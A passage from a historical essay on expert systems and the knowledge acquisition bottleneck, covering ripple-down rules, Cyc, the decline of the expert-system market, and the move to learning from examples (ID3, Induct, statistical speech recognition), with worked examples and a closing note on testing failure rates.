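Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain, but the rewriting was still under way, so they could not draw on years of use. The project also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because Digital's products had become too complex for one person to know.

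Engineers at AT&T went further and gave up rules as the main form of knowledge. Their configurator for telephone equipment, PROSE, stored descriptions of the products instead. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a shelf with seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack. PROSE stored the limit that the number of signal packs may not exceed seven minus the number of monitoring packs. This limit holds whichever kind of pack the program places first, and the program could use it both to design configurations and to check those drawn up by customers. However, some AT&T products changed nearly as fast as Digital's, and the engineers still had to enter every change in time for customers to order the new version.

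### GARVAN-ES1 and what experts mean by a reason

GARVAN-ES1, a much smaller rule base, also became difficult to maintain. It interpreted thyroid blood tests in Sydney from 1984, producing about 6,000 reports a year. Its builders developed it while the laboratory was using it, and it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

Paul Compton, who helped build GARVAN-ES1, came to think that the problem was how engineers used what experts told them. Drawing on that system, Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argue that experts never report how they reached a decision. Instead they justify it, and the justification depends on the question. A specialist explaining why a patient has one disease and not another will mention whatever separates those two, but would mention something else if the alternative were a third disease. Both answers are accurate in context, but problems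 arise when an engineer enters one as a general rule without that context.

Compton and Jansen's claim that experts never report how they reach a judgment, but only justify it, is a strong conclusion to draw from one system. PUFF's lung specialist supplied rules that agreed well with an expert's diagnoses on new cases, whether they described his reasoning or only justified his conclusions. But Compton and Jansen's account does explain why a rule added for one case so often gave wrong results on another. It also suggests a remedy, which is to store each justification together with the situation that prompted it.

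### Ripple-down rules, worked through

With ripple-down rules, the expert corrects a wrong conclusion by adding an exception to the rule that gave it, rather than rewriting the rule. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, show the method on part of the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1. Each rule's name gives its case and diagnosis numbers, so rule 25.11 is the one the expert added for case 25, with diagnosis 11. The rules refer to three blood measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone; FTI, an index of another thyroid hormone; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

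A new patient, case 41, has low T3, low FTI and high TSH. The program proceeds like this:

1. Rule 0.00 has no conditions and gives diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder, to everyone. The program then looks for exceptions.
2. Rule 1.46 needs high T3, so it fails, and the program moves on to the next exception to rule 0.00.
3. Rule 2.32 needs low T3 and low FTI. It succeeds, so the diagnosis becomes 32, and the program looks for exceptions to this rule.
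4. Rule 25.11 needs only high TSH. It succeeds, so the diagnosis becomes 11.

Rule 25.11 has no exceptions yet, so 11 is the answer. The expert says that it should be 15. The program then shows the expert the new case beside case 25, the only earlier case that rule 25.11 has decided. These are the features on which the two differ, with two other cases for comparison:

| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 | Case 79 |
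|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | true | false | true | true |
| Ovulatory | false | true | false | true |
| TSH borderline marker | missing | missing | high | missing |
| "No comment" field | true | true | false | false |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

The new rule has to cover case 41 and exclude case 25. Any of the four differences would do that, alone or combined. The expert chose the first, so rule 41.15 reads "if sick is true, diagnosis 15", and the program tests it only after rule 25.11 has succeeded. The expert's knowledge matters in this choice because a serious illness can itself disturb thyroid hormones, which makes "sick" a sensible condition, while a field called "no comment" is probably about paperwork.

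The table also illustrates Compton and Jansen's point. Three of the four patients are sick, each with a different diagnosis. "If the patient is sick, diagnosis 15" would be a terrible rule on its own, but it is a good reason for giving case 41 diagnosis 15 when case 25 got diagnosis 11.

### Why the damage stays in one place

In a ripple-down system, every case gets its diagnosis from exactly one rule, the last one that succeeded on its path. The program tries the new rule, 41.15, only on cases that rule 25.11 would otherwise have decided, so the new rule cannot change the diagnosis of a case that rule 1.46 or rule 2.32 decides. The expert therefore has to check the new rule only against the earlier cases that rule 25.11 decided, and here there is just one.

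The same holds when a rule is missing rather than too broad. Case 79 has low T3 and low FTI but no TSH result, so rule 25.11 fails and rule 2.32 gives the answer 32, but the expert wants 14. The new rule goes after rule 25.11 as another exception to rule 2.32, so only cases that rule 2.32 used to decide can reach it. Case 2 is the only such case, so the expert compares it with case 79 and picks conditions that separate them.

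Editing rule 25.11 directly would have been riskier. If the expert had added "and sick is false" to it, case 41 would no longer have matched the rule and would have fallen back to rule 2.32, which gives 32, another wrong answer. Gaines and Compton point out that anyone who edits a rule must also check the cases under the rule above it.

Sometimes the faulty rule covers several earlier cases, and no single feature distinguishes the new case from all of them. The expert can then combine features, or let the new rule cover a few old cases and write another exception for them. If two cases match on every feature but need different diagnoses, the expert has to find more data, introduce a new feature, or accept that the program cannot tell them apart.

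The guarantee covers only cases the system has already decided. Any future patient who meets the conditions of rule 25.11 and is sick will get diagnosis 15, even if that is wrong, until somebody notices. An exception also applies only to the rule it is attached to, so if sickness matters under five rules, the expert may have to say so five times. This repetition is probably one reason the hand-built version had about 550 rules, while a program that learned ripple-down rules from the same cases needed 174.

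### Two rules a day and ten an hour

Gaines and Compton report that the effective rate of adding rules rose with a new method from about two a day to ten an hour, a fortyfold gain assuming an eight-hour day. The comparison favors the new method because the slow rate comes from developing GARVAN-ES1 and the fast one from rebuilding it, when the team already had the cases, the list of diagnoses and the vocabulary. Compton also devised the new method.

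Later use of ripple-down rules is better evidence that rules remain easy to add over the years, although it comes largely from the method's supporters. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book that promotes the method, describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee pathologist added about 2,000 rules, all but the first 200 or so after the system was in routine use. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, and a pathologist checked each comment.

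Members of the PEIRS group then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, and most of the figures in the appendix come from its website. According to the appendix, there are more than 800 rule bases at over 90 sites, and more than 28 million patient reports a year. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training. One rule base reached 3,000 rules in eight years, with about 28 hours of work on rules in the first year and ten or fewer in each later year. That is about 100 hours in all, or two minutes a rule, which fits the company's figure of a minute or two. Compton has a small shareholding in the company, according to a footnote.

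Entering a rule takes two minutes, but by then the pathologist has already noticed that a report is wrong and seen which feature of the data explains it, using skills that took years to acquire. SACON's figure of about four hours a rule included deciding what the rules should be about. In a pathology laboratory, much of that work is done before anyone opens the program, because the tests have names and units and pathologists have commented on them for decades.

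The method has other limits. It corrects only the errors that somebody catches, and customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems now send out over 80% of their patient-specific reports without a human check. A case that no rule covers receives the default conclusion, which in the thyroid example is "no thyroid disorder", though researchers have built versions that warn of unfamiliar cases. The method also does not protect a system from changes in the software around it. PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases or receive its comments.

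Ripple-down rules have also not spread widely on their own. In all but one of the industrial uses the appendix lists, someone who had already worked with the method had promoted it.

### Cyc, or writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle, failing on cases their builders had not foreseen, because they knew nothing outside their fields. MYCIN, for example, accepted a male patient with amniotic fluid because none of its rules covered the common knowledge that men do not have it. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) presented the project as a cure for both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and planned to build the knowledge base over the next decade.

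*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) starts from Feigenbaum's claim that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to perform a complex task well. It adds the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that when something unexpected happens, a program must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. A program that knows only about infections can do neither. On this view, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck would ease as the knowledge base grew, because the program could use what it already knew to take in more.

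By 1995 the project had taken a person-century of work. Lenat (1995), in an article also called *CYC*, counted about 100,000 general concepts and a million axioms entered by hand, with millions more that the program had inferred. At 2,000 working hours a year, the hand-entered axioms come to about five an hour. This is much faster than SACON's team managed, but an axiom of common sense can be a single fact, and writing it doesn't require interviewing a specialist.

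The problem was that common sense has no obvious end, not speed. Eleven years after the project began, Lenat was still describing some applications that existed and others that soon would. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, found customers for particular jobs, such as the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers find groups of patients in its records. At the 2018 reunion, which Lenat attended, Peter Friedland, a founder of another company, said that Lenat's strategy had been to stay small and last long enough to find out whether he was right. Lenat agreed with the comparison to a tortoise and a hare.

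When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had survived for almost forty years, unlike most projects of its generation. But it had not achieved the aim of the Breadth Hypothesis, which was to provide a foundation on which other people could build expert systems. Language models had meanwhile learned broad everyday knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as axioms. Lenat and Feigenbaum were arguably right that a program needs breadth to cope with surprises, and wrong about the practical way to supply it.

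### How much of the decline the bottleneck explains

Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but the actual market was about a tenth of that. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, and about a third were still thriving.

Feigenbaum repeated the explanation he had given in 1977. At the reunion, he recalled that in 1987 he had asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America about expert systems. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

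Gill's results seem to contradict this, because most of the systems in the survey had not failed on technical or economic grounds. Users did not accept them, developers left, companies changed their priorities, or nobody managed the move from development to maintenance. However, the loss of developers and the failed handovers look a lot like the knowledge acquisition bottleneck at a later stage. Digital needed a year of outside help to get through the same handover. The survey also covers only finished systems, so it leaves out those that companies gave up or never started because the knowledge was too hard to get.

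The collapse of the market for special hardware, often given as a rival explanation for the decline of expert systems, explains why the hardware makers failed but not why the rest of the trade faded. Many early tools ran on expensive computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Holloway's *The Second AI Winter (1987–1993)* recounts that in 1987 Apple's and IBM's desktop machines became cheaper and more powerful than these computers, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

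Sales of expert system tools for ordinary computers were still growing, according to a trade newsletter's estimates. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) put sales of mainframe tools at about $11 million in 1988 and $22 million in 1989. Sales of mid-sized tools, for personal computers and workstations, rose from $23.5 million to about $30 million. The newsletter warned that no single number was reliable, and both kinds of tool had sold far fewer copies than it had forecast, but it still expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990. At the reunion 28 years later, its editor, Paul Harmon, thought there had never been enough demand for large expert systems.

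Poor integration did more damage, and PEIRS is the clearest case. It had an easy way to acquire knowledge and an expert who maintained it, yet it ended because a new hospital system could not exchange data with it. Feigenbaum described a similar problem at Shell, where a research group was interested but the manager of the company's main computers thought it crazy to put Lisp on them. Harmon's newsletter reported in 1989 that buyers were choosing tools that ran on the machines they already had. Vendors could fix poor integration in time, though, and the mainframe vendors were doing so.

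Relational databases, which store facts in tables, grew into an enormous business over the same years. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, argues that companies preferred them because tables are far easier to build and maintain than rules. This is mostly another way of describing the bottleneck, since a clerk can type in a customer's address but somebody has to get a rule out of an expert. At the reunion, Denny Brown of the expert-system company Teknowledge pointed out that databases also had a standard language, SQL, while expert systems had none. Others replied that standards follow success, and that databases were replacing systems every company already had.

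Part of the decline was also a change of name. Feigenbaum recalled that Oracle employees at one of his mid-1980s tutorials decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could build the whole idea into their own product. In another session of the reunion, recorded by the Computer History Museum, Reid Smith, who had reviewed papers on applied AI for 30 years, said authors had stopped writing about expert systems because "everybody does it". Other products absorbed expert systems, which accounts for some of the vendors' losses and means a count of expert-system companies understates how much people still used rules.

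According to Harmon, several of the old expert system vendors ended up selling tools for "business rules", mostly to banks and government agencies, and Wells Fargo at one time had about 300 people working on them. Staff took procedures from manuals and rulebooks and entered them as rules that an inference engine could enforce. Harmon called this knowledge very easy to capture compared with interviewing an expert. If hardware or integration had been the main obstacle, rules from experts and rules from manuals should have suffered about equally. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck better explains why rules from manuals found a steady market and rules from experts did not. The failures of 1987 and 1988 owe more to the Lisp machines and to what Brad Allen, of the vendor Inference, called an illusion. Government money and early adopters had brought his company a million dollars a month soon after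 its product shipped, but those customers then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

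## How learning from examples replaces rule writing and tolerates noise

Experts who cannot state a rule can usually still diagnose a case. In the 1970s researchers began to collect such diagnoses and let a program find the rules. Quinlan (1986) explained in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviews were too slow, since they produced a few rules per person per day and a complex expert system could need thousands. His program ID3 takes a table of past cases and builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. Companies soon sold programs descended from this work, and Westinghouse reported that one of them had raised revenue from a fuel-enrichment application by more than ten million dollars a year.

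### Growing a tree from ten cases

Suppose a hospital has records of ten blood infections caused by gram-negative rods. In this invented example, every anaerobic organism is actually bacteroides, but a clerk has entered the wrong result for case 5.

| Case | Anaerobic? | Entered through the gut? | Patient over 60? | Recorded organism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | bacteroides |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | bacteroides |
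| 3 | yes | yes | no | bacteroides |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | bacteroides |
| 5 | yes | no | no | other (wrong) |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | other |
| 7 | no | yes | no | other |
| 8 | no | no | yes | other |
| 9 | no | no | no | other |
| 10 | no | no | yes | other |

ID3 has to choose which question to put at the top of the tree. It measures how mixed a group of cases is, in bits. If a share p of the group is bacteroides, the figure is

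−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A group with only one kind of organism scores 0, and an even split scores 1. The ten cases include four bacteroides and six others, so they score 0.971.

Splitting the ten cases by whether the organism is anaerobic gives two groups of five. The anaerobic group has four bacteroides and one other, so its entropy is 0.722 bits. The second group is all "other", so its entropy is 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.361 bits, down from 0.971 before the split. Quinlan calls this reduction of 0.610 bits the information gain. Splitting on the gut question gains only 0.125 bits, and splitting on age gains nothing, because each age group contains two bacteroides and three others. ID3 therefore splits on oxygen first.

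All the cases on the "no" branch are "other", so that branch is finished. The "yes" branch still has four bacteroides and one "other". In its basic form ID3 continues until every group is pure, so it repeats the calculation on these five cases. The gut question now gains 0.322 and the age question 0.171. Splitting on the gut leaves cases 4 and 5 together, and only age separates them. The finished tree works like this:

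- If the organism is not anaerobic, it is something other than bacteroides.
- If it is anaerobic and entered through the gut, it is bacteroides.
- If it is anaerobic and entered elsewhere, it is bacteroides in patients over 60 and something else in younger ones.

This tree matches all ten records, including the one with the typing mistake. A tree that stopped after the oxygen question would match only nine records, but it would be right about all ten patients. The larger tree turns the mistake into a medical rule, and it will misdiagnose every younger patient whose anaerobic infection started in, say, a wound. It also relies on age, which had no value as an opening question. Quinlan gives a similar example with 14 Saturday mornings, each labeled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. The correct tree has 8 nodes, counting both questions and answers. If one morning's label is changed,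 the smallest tree that fits all 14 has 12 nodes.

### When to stop

Quinlan's remedy was a chi-square test, which compares the groups a question produces with the groups expected if the question had nothing to do with the answer. For the oxygen question, with four bacteroides out of ten, each group of five should contain two by chance, but the real groups contain four and none. The test statistic is 6.67, just above the 6.63 required at Quinlan's suggested 99% confidence level, so the tree keeps this question. For the gut question the statistic is 1.88, so the tree stops there. It labels the mixed group with its more common answer, bacteroides, and the clerk's mistake has no effect.

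Ten cases are too few for this test, which is unreliable when the expected numbers are small, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands.

Another weakness of information gain is that it favours features with many possible values. If the table had a column for the patient's record number, a question with ten branches, one per number, would gain the full 0.971 bits and go to the top of the tree, but it would be useless for an eleventh patient. Researchers in Ljubljana noticed this bias when their program, ASSISTANT, chose a patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over features that specialists considered more relevant. They changed the program so that every question had only two branches.

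### A rule that is right seven times out of ten

Gaines and Compton, whose ripple-down rules let an expert correct errors by adding exceptions, also wrote a program, Induct, that learns such rules from data. It judges a candidate rule by the probability that choosing cases at random would do as well. Let p be the share of all cases that have the diagnosis. A rule picks out s cases and is right about c of them. The probability of getting c or more right by picking s cases at random is

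r = Σ C(s, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to i = s,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of s.

Take a diagnosis that a quarter of patients have, so p is 0.25. One rule covers ten patients and is right about seven. Its r is

0.00309 + 0.00039 + 0.00003 + 0.000001 = 0.0035,

where the terms are the probabilities of exactly seven, eight, nine and ten correct. Another rule covers three patients and is right about all of them. Its r is 0.25³, or 0.0156. The rule that makes mistakes is better supported, because three correct guesses in a row are over four times as likely by luck. A perfect rule would need five cases to overtake it, since 0.25⁴ is 0.0039 and 0.25⁵ is 0.001.

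A program that accepted only rules with no exceptions in its data would keep the rule with three cases and reject the one with ten. If it then added conditions to repair the broad rule, it would end up describing individual patients. Induct, with a threshold of 1%, instead keeps the broad rule and searches the three misses for an exception, which has to pass the same test. If the misses are random errors, no exception is likely to pass. If they share a cause, an exception may well pass once there are enough misses.

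The rule's value also depends on the base rate. If 60% of patients had the diagnosis, ten patients picked at random would include seven or more who had it 38% of the time, and the rule would be worth very little.

Gaines and Compton tried Induct on an artificial problem of Quinlan's. The answer depends on nine yes/no features in three groups of three, and is yes if all the features in any one group are present. The data also include an irrelevant tenth feature, and 10% of them contain errors. ID3 produced a tree with 187 nodes. At the 1% threshold, Induct produced four rules that exactly captured the pattern and had a 10% error rate on the test cases, the lowest possible.

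The value of r can make a rule look better than it should, because r is the probability for a single rule, while a learning program tries many conditions and keeps the best. If it tried 100 unrelated conditions with no predictive value, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed at the 1% threshold. The right threshold also varies with the data. On the thyroid cases from the Garvan laboratory, Gaines and Compton got the best balance of size and accuracy at 37.5%, presumably because those records held few errors and a strict threshold discarded real but rare patterns.

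### How much noise is too much

Quinlan measured the effect of noise on 551 chess positions, each described by 39 yes/no features. He replaced a set percentage of the values at random, grew a tree with the chi-square test, and tested it on freshly corrupted copies of the positions. At a noise level of 5%, the error rate was 2.6% with noise only in the answers, 1.3% with noise only in the most sensitive feature, and 11.9% with noise in every feature. About half of the random replacements leave a yes/no value unchanged, so roughly 2.5% of the values changed. With 39 features, about 63% of the positions would still have had at least one wrong value, yet the tree classified about 88% of all the positions correctly.

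The error rate rose quickly after that, reaching 27.8% when Quinlan corrupted 20% of the values in every feature. He also found that cleaning the training data can increase errors. When the cases to be classified were very noisy, a tree grown from perfect data did worse than one grown from data with similar noise, because the first tree relied on features that were no longer dependable.

Real medical records gave a similar result. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) learned rules from 70% of the patients in each of three sets of records from Ljubljana and tested them on the rest, repeating the experiment four times. They then removed the parts of the rules that were based on a single patient, and later kept only the most common pattern for each diagnosis.

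| Task | All learned rules | Without one-patient patterns | One pattern per diagnosis | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node disease | 81% | 80% | 82% | 85% (estimate) |
| Return of breast cancer | 60% | 66% | 68% | 64% |
| Site of the original tumour | 39% | 41% | 29% | 42% |

For breast cancer, the shortest version of the rules has 7 conditions, compared with 160 in the full version, and is more accurate. Most of those 160 conditions evidently described chance patterns in the training data. The tumour task has 22 possible sites and few patients for each, so cutting the rules to one pattern per site removed real knowledge. The AQ15 team trimmed the rules after learning them, whereas Clark and Niblett's program CN2 applies statistical tests while learning them.

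### Experts' rules against learned rules

The best-known comparison is the soybean study that Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published in 1980, in which learned rules far outscored the pathologists' own. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie cite an earlier version from 1976, in which the experts' rules scored 83% and the learned rules more than 99%. They treat it as a regular finding that experts supply good examples more easily than good rules.

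The design favoured the learner in several ways. The training set had 290 cases and the test set had 340, according to *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes Ming Tan and Jeff Schlimmer supplied with a public copy of the data. Each of 15 diseases had 10, 20 or 40 training cases, and the test set had nearly the same proportions. Another learning program did almost as well on the same split, scoring 97.1%, and two researchers published an explanation of why the diagnoses in this collection are so easy to predict. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) add in *Classification Accuracy* that the soybean learner already contained knowledge taken from experts, so Michalski and Chilausky had compared experts' rules with a mixture of expertise and learning.

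The data also had faults. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports an analysis by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules from the public copy. She found 144 plants recorded as having a normal stem but also as having "lodged", or fallen over, which is a contradiction. Somebody had probably swapped the codes for yes and no in the lodging column. The error affected only the experts' rule for brown stem rot, which mentions lodging. When Edwards corrected the data, that rule gave 73 fewer false alarms. The average share of cases the experts' rules identified rose only from 82.9% to 83.0%, so the swap does not explain their weak performance.

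A learning program would not have detected the swap. Quinlan points out that reversing every value of a yes/no feature loses no information. A program trained and tested on the swapped column would reverse the condition in its rule and score just as well. The error would show only when someone used the rule on a real plant.

Edwards found a similar problem with rainfall. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low. The affected plants had normal or low rainfall in the public data, but normal or high rainfall in another copy that Michalski's group sent her. She could not tell which copy was correct. The learned rule matched its data, so if those data were wrong, the rule would be wrong too, despite its high score.

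Ben-David and Mandel compared rules written by students with neural networks that were given no expert knowledge. Students graded 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four qualities such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then wrote rules meant to reproduce their grades. Neural networks trained on 70% of each student's grades predicted the rest with a mean squared error of 0.319, against 1.269 for the student's rules, and the network was more accurate for all 14 students. The rules did worse than always guessing the average grade, which would have given an error of about 0.98, since the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99.

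These students were not specialists, and nobody revised their first drafts, while real expert systems go through many rounds of correction. Only 14 of the 39 who graded lecturers finished writing rules they were satisfied with. The experiment is better evidence about the effort involved. Most students graded the lecturers in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour to write the rules.

### Ten years of thyroid tests

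The Garvan data allow a fairer test because the hand-built rules came from an expert with a good method. Gaines and Compton report results for rules made from 8,000 cases and tested on the next 1,514.

| Method | Rules | Errors on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3 | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

That is about 42 patients misdiagnosed by the expert's rules and 35 by Induct's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Induct's gain was in speed and size. It modelled all 9,514 cases in 154 seconds, using 174 rules with 478 conditions, compared with 550 hand-written rules with 731 conditions. The expert had worked from one wrong diagnosis at a time, whereas Induct could count every relevant case before choosing its conditions.

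The laboratory also had 43,472 cases from late 1979 to early 1990, so Gaines and Compton could reconstruct what would have happened if Induct had run throughout. They divided the cases into eight successive periods and learned rules from each. The table gives the percentage of errors those rules made on later periods.

| Tested on period | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
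| Rules from the period just before | 4.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Rules from period 1, never updated | 4.3 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

Rules from period 1 had an error rate of 0.5% on data from that period. By the fifth period they were wrong for one patient in seven, because of what researchers now call distribution shift.

In a finer-grained version of the test, Gaines and Compton rebuilt the rules after every 500 cases, or about every six weeks, using all the cases so far, and tested them on the next 500. The error rate fell to a low level in late 1982, rose in 1983 and 1984 with a major change in late 1984, then declined steadily to under 2% in the later years. They attribute the 1984 disruption to new procedures that the hospital introduced when work on the expert system began, which made the old records a worse guide to new patients.

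### Speech recognition and the noisy channel

Speech recognition is a harder case for rule writers than thyroid disease, because no two people pronounce a word identically and one person rarely does so twice. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how the group he led at IBM treated the problem from 1972. His field was information theory, which studies how to recover a message after it has passed through an unreliable channel. The words a speaker intends are the message, W. The speaker's voice and the microphone are the channel, and the sound that reaches the computer is A. The computer should choose the words that are most probable given the sound. By Bayes' theorem,

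P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A).

P(A) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and look for the W with the largest P(A | W) × P(W).

P(A | W) is the acoustic model, which estimates how likely those words are to produce that sound. P(W) is the language model, which estimates how likely anyone is to say those words. Suppose, with invented figures, that the acoustic model assigns the sound a probability of 0.002 given "the chip has sailed" and 0.001 given "the ship has sailed". If people say the second sentence a thousand times as often, its product P(A | W)P(W) is 500 times larger, so the program prints "ship" even though "chip" matched the sound better.

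The acoustic model used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of states, roughly one or more for each sound. Each state has probabilities for moving to the next state and for producing each kind of acoustic signal. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings.

For the language model, the group counted sequences of three words in IBM's internal correspondence. The estimated probability of "sailed" after "ship has" is the number of times "ship has sailed" occurs divided by the number of times "ship has" occurs. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are 125 billion possible sequences, so most never occur in any collection of text, and a count of zero would make the program certain to get such a sentence wrong. The group therefore mixed in the figures for shorter sequences. If "ship has sailed" never occurs, "sailed" follows "has" 0.2% of the time and "sailed"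 is 0.01% of all words, then weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00061.

The program calculates the best weights from data too.

Hand-written phonetic rules did badly here for the same reason that strict rules do badly on noisy records. If a rule rejects "ship" because the opening sound is slightly off, no later evidence can restore the right answer. In the statistical system, a poor match only lowers a score, and the rest of the sentence can make up for it. There were also too many rules to write, because a sound changes with its neighbours, and about 50 basic sounds give 125,000 combinations of a sound with the one before and the one after. That was too many even for the statistical method, so the IBM group used decision trees to cluster similar combinations.

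The linguists on the project did not supply an alternative. One of them, Stan Petrick, told his colleagues, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never made one.

The US defence research agency ARPA ran a speech project over the same years. Jelinek says that Dragon, a system built on hidden Markov models by two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, was clearly the best, ahead of systems that relied on templates and hand-written rules. He was not a neutral judge, and historians usually credit one of those other systems, Harpy, with meeting the project's targets. The statistical approach won gradually over the following decade. By 1984 IBM could transcribe sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary almost as fast as people read them aloud, but only if the system had learned the reader's voice and the reader paused between words.

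### "The Bitter Lesson" and its limits

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalises from cases like this one. He argues that general methods that use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout the history of AI. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it improves without new ideas. Building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, he writes, but later it stops helping and even gets in the way.

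Gaines and Compton noted that a project may start with plenty of expertise but too few cases to learn from, so they recommend that experts write the rules first and that induction take over once cases have accumulated. The soybean data contain an extreme example of too few cases. Besides the 15 diseases that researchers used, the public copy has four categories with six, six, four and one cases, which the researchers left out as too small. A pathologist could have written a rule for one of these, herbicide injury, without waiting for more cases.

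The supply of data can grow faster in Sutton's examples than in this one. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, but the Garvan laboratory produced 43,472 thyroid reports in about ten years, and faster computers would not have produced more. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's pattern and asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply.

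Some human knowledge also remains in the winning systems. IBM's recogniser used a dictionary of pronunciations, and modern vision networks still use convolution, as Sutton himself says. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, which builds in the assumption that an edge or an eye looks the same wherever it appears. This knowledge was more general than 500 rules about bacteria and took much less effort to write down.

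The argument that examples are too scarce is weaker for language models, because a model trained on a vast amount of general text can often perform a task from a handful of examples. The argument still applies in part, since somebody must have written something relevant.

### Where the bottleneck went

The most obvious new work is labeling, since every training case needs an answer and usually a person has to supply it. Judging cases is quicker than writing rules, as the students found, and it may not need the best experts. When IBM wanted English sentences marked up with their grammatical structure in 1987, Jelinek's group put quantity ahead of quality and preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists. Housewives in Lancaster did the work, led by someone who had not finished school. The group expected the annotators' mistakes to cancel out, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random,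 like those Quinlan simulated. If all the annotators misunderstand a construction in the same way, more sentences will only reinforce the error.

Labels also cannot be more reliable than the judgement behind them. The specialists who evaluated MYCIN often disagreed, so a program trained on one specialist's verdicts would often be wrong in another's view.

Rule induction eased the knowledge acquisition bottleneck less than enthusiasts hoped, because people still had to choose the features. Bloomfield, a critic of the method, had a commercial package called Expert-Ease learn from the coordinates of points which ones lay on the line x = y. It produced a clumsy rule because it had no feature for whether the two coordinates were equal. Bratko and Michie replied that the available terms limit hand-written rules in the same way, and that induction helps experts see which features are missing. (Donald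 Michie was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease.) Bloomfield answered that an expert has to think hard about the subject to know whether a new feature matters, and that induction was supposed to make this slow work unnecessary.

Early programs that learned from examples still relied on people to choose the features. Michalski's team chose the 41 soybean descriptors by hand, bearing in mind what a grower could see without a microscope. Pathologists at St Vincent's Hospital, who wrote ripple-down rules themselves, kept introducing new features, and Gaines and Compton concede that no program could have learned some of these from the existing data. Neural networks later eased the problem in vision and speech by learning their own features from raw images and sound, but they needed far more data and computation.

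Computation was once the tightest limit. IBM began working on speech recognition partly because it feared that customers would run out of uses for faster machines, and someone suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power. A company can buy more computation, but not records of patients who have not yet fallen ill.

Spending more money therefore helps least with data coverage. A learner has no basis for a decision where it has no cases, and the original ID3 gave no answer when it reached such a gap. Cases also go out of date. To keep the Garvan rules current as Gaines and Compton did in their reconstruction, the laboratory would have needed 500 new diagnoses about every six weeks. People would have had to check them, because a program that learns from its own unchecked diagnoses will repeat its mistakes.

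## How learned models fail and what testing can show

Suppose a program answers n test cases and gets all of them right. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a program that fails on a share p of cases will pass n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of such a run is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a system passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is above 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the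 tester would need roughly 4,700 trials to make the same claim. With ten trials and no failures, as in MYCIN's meningitis trial, the limit is 26%.

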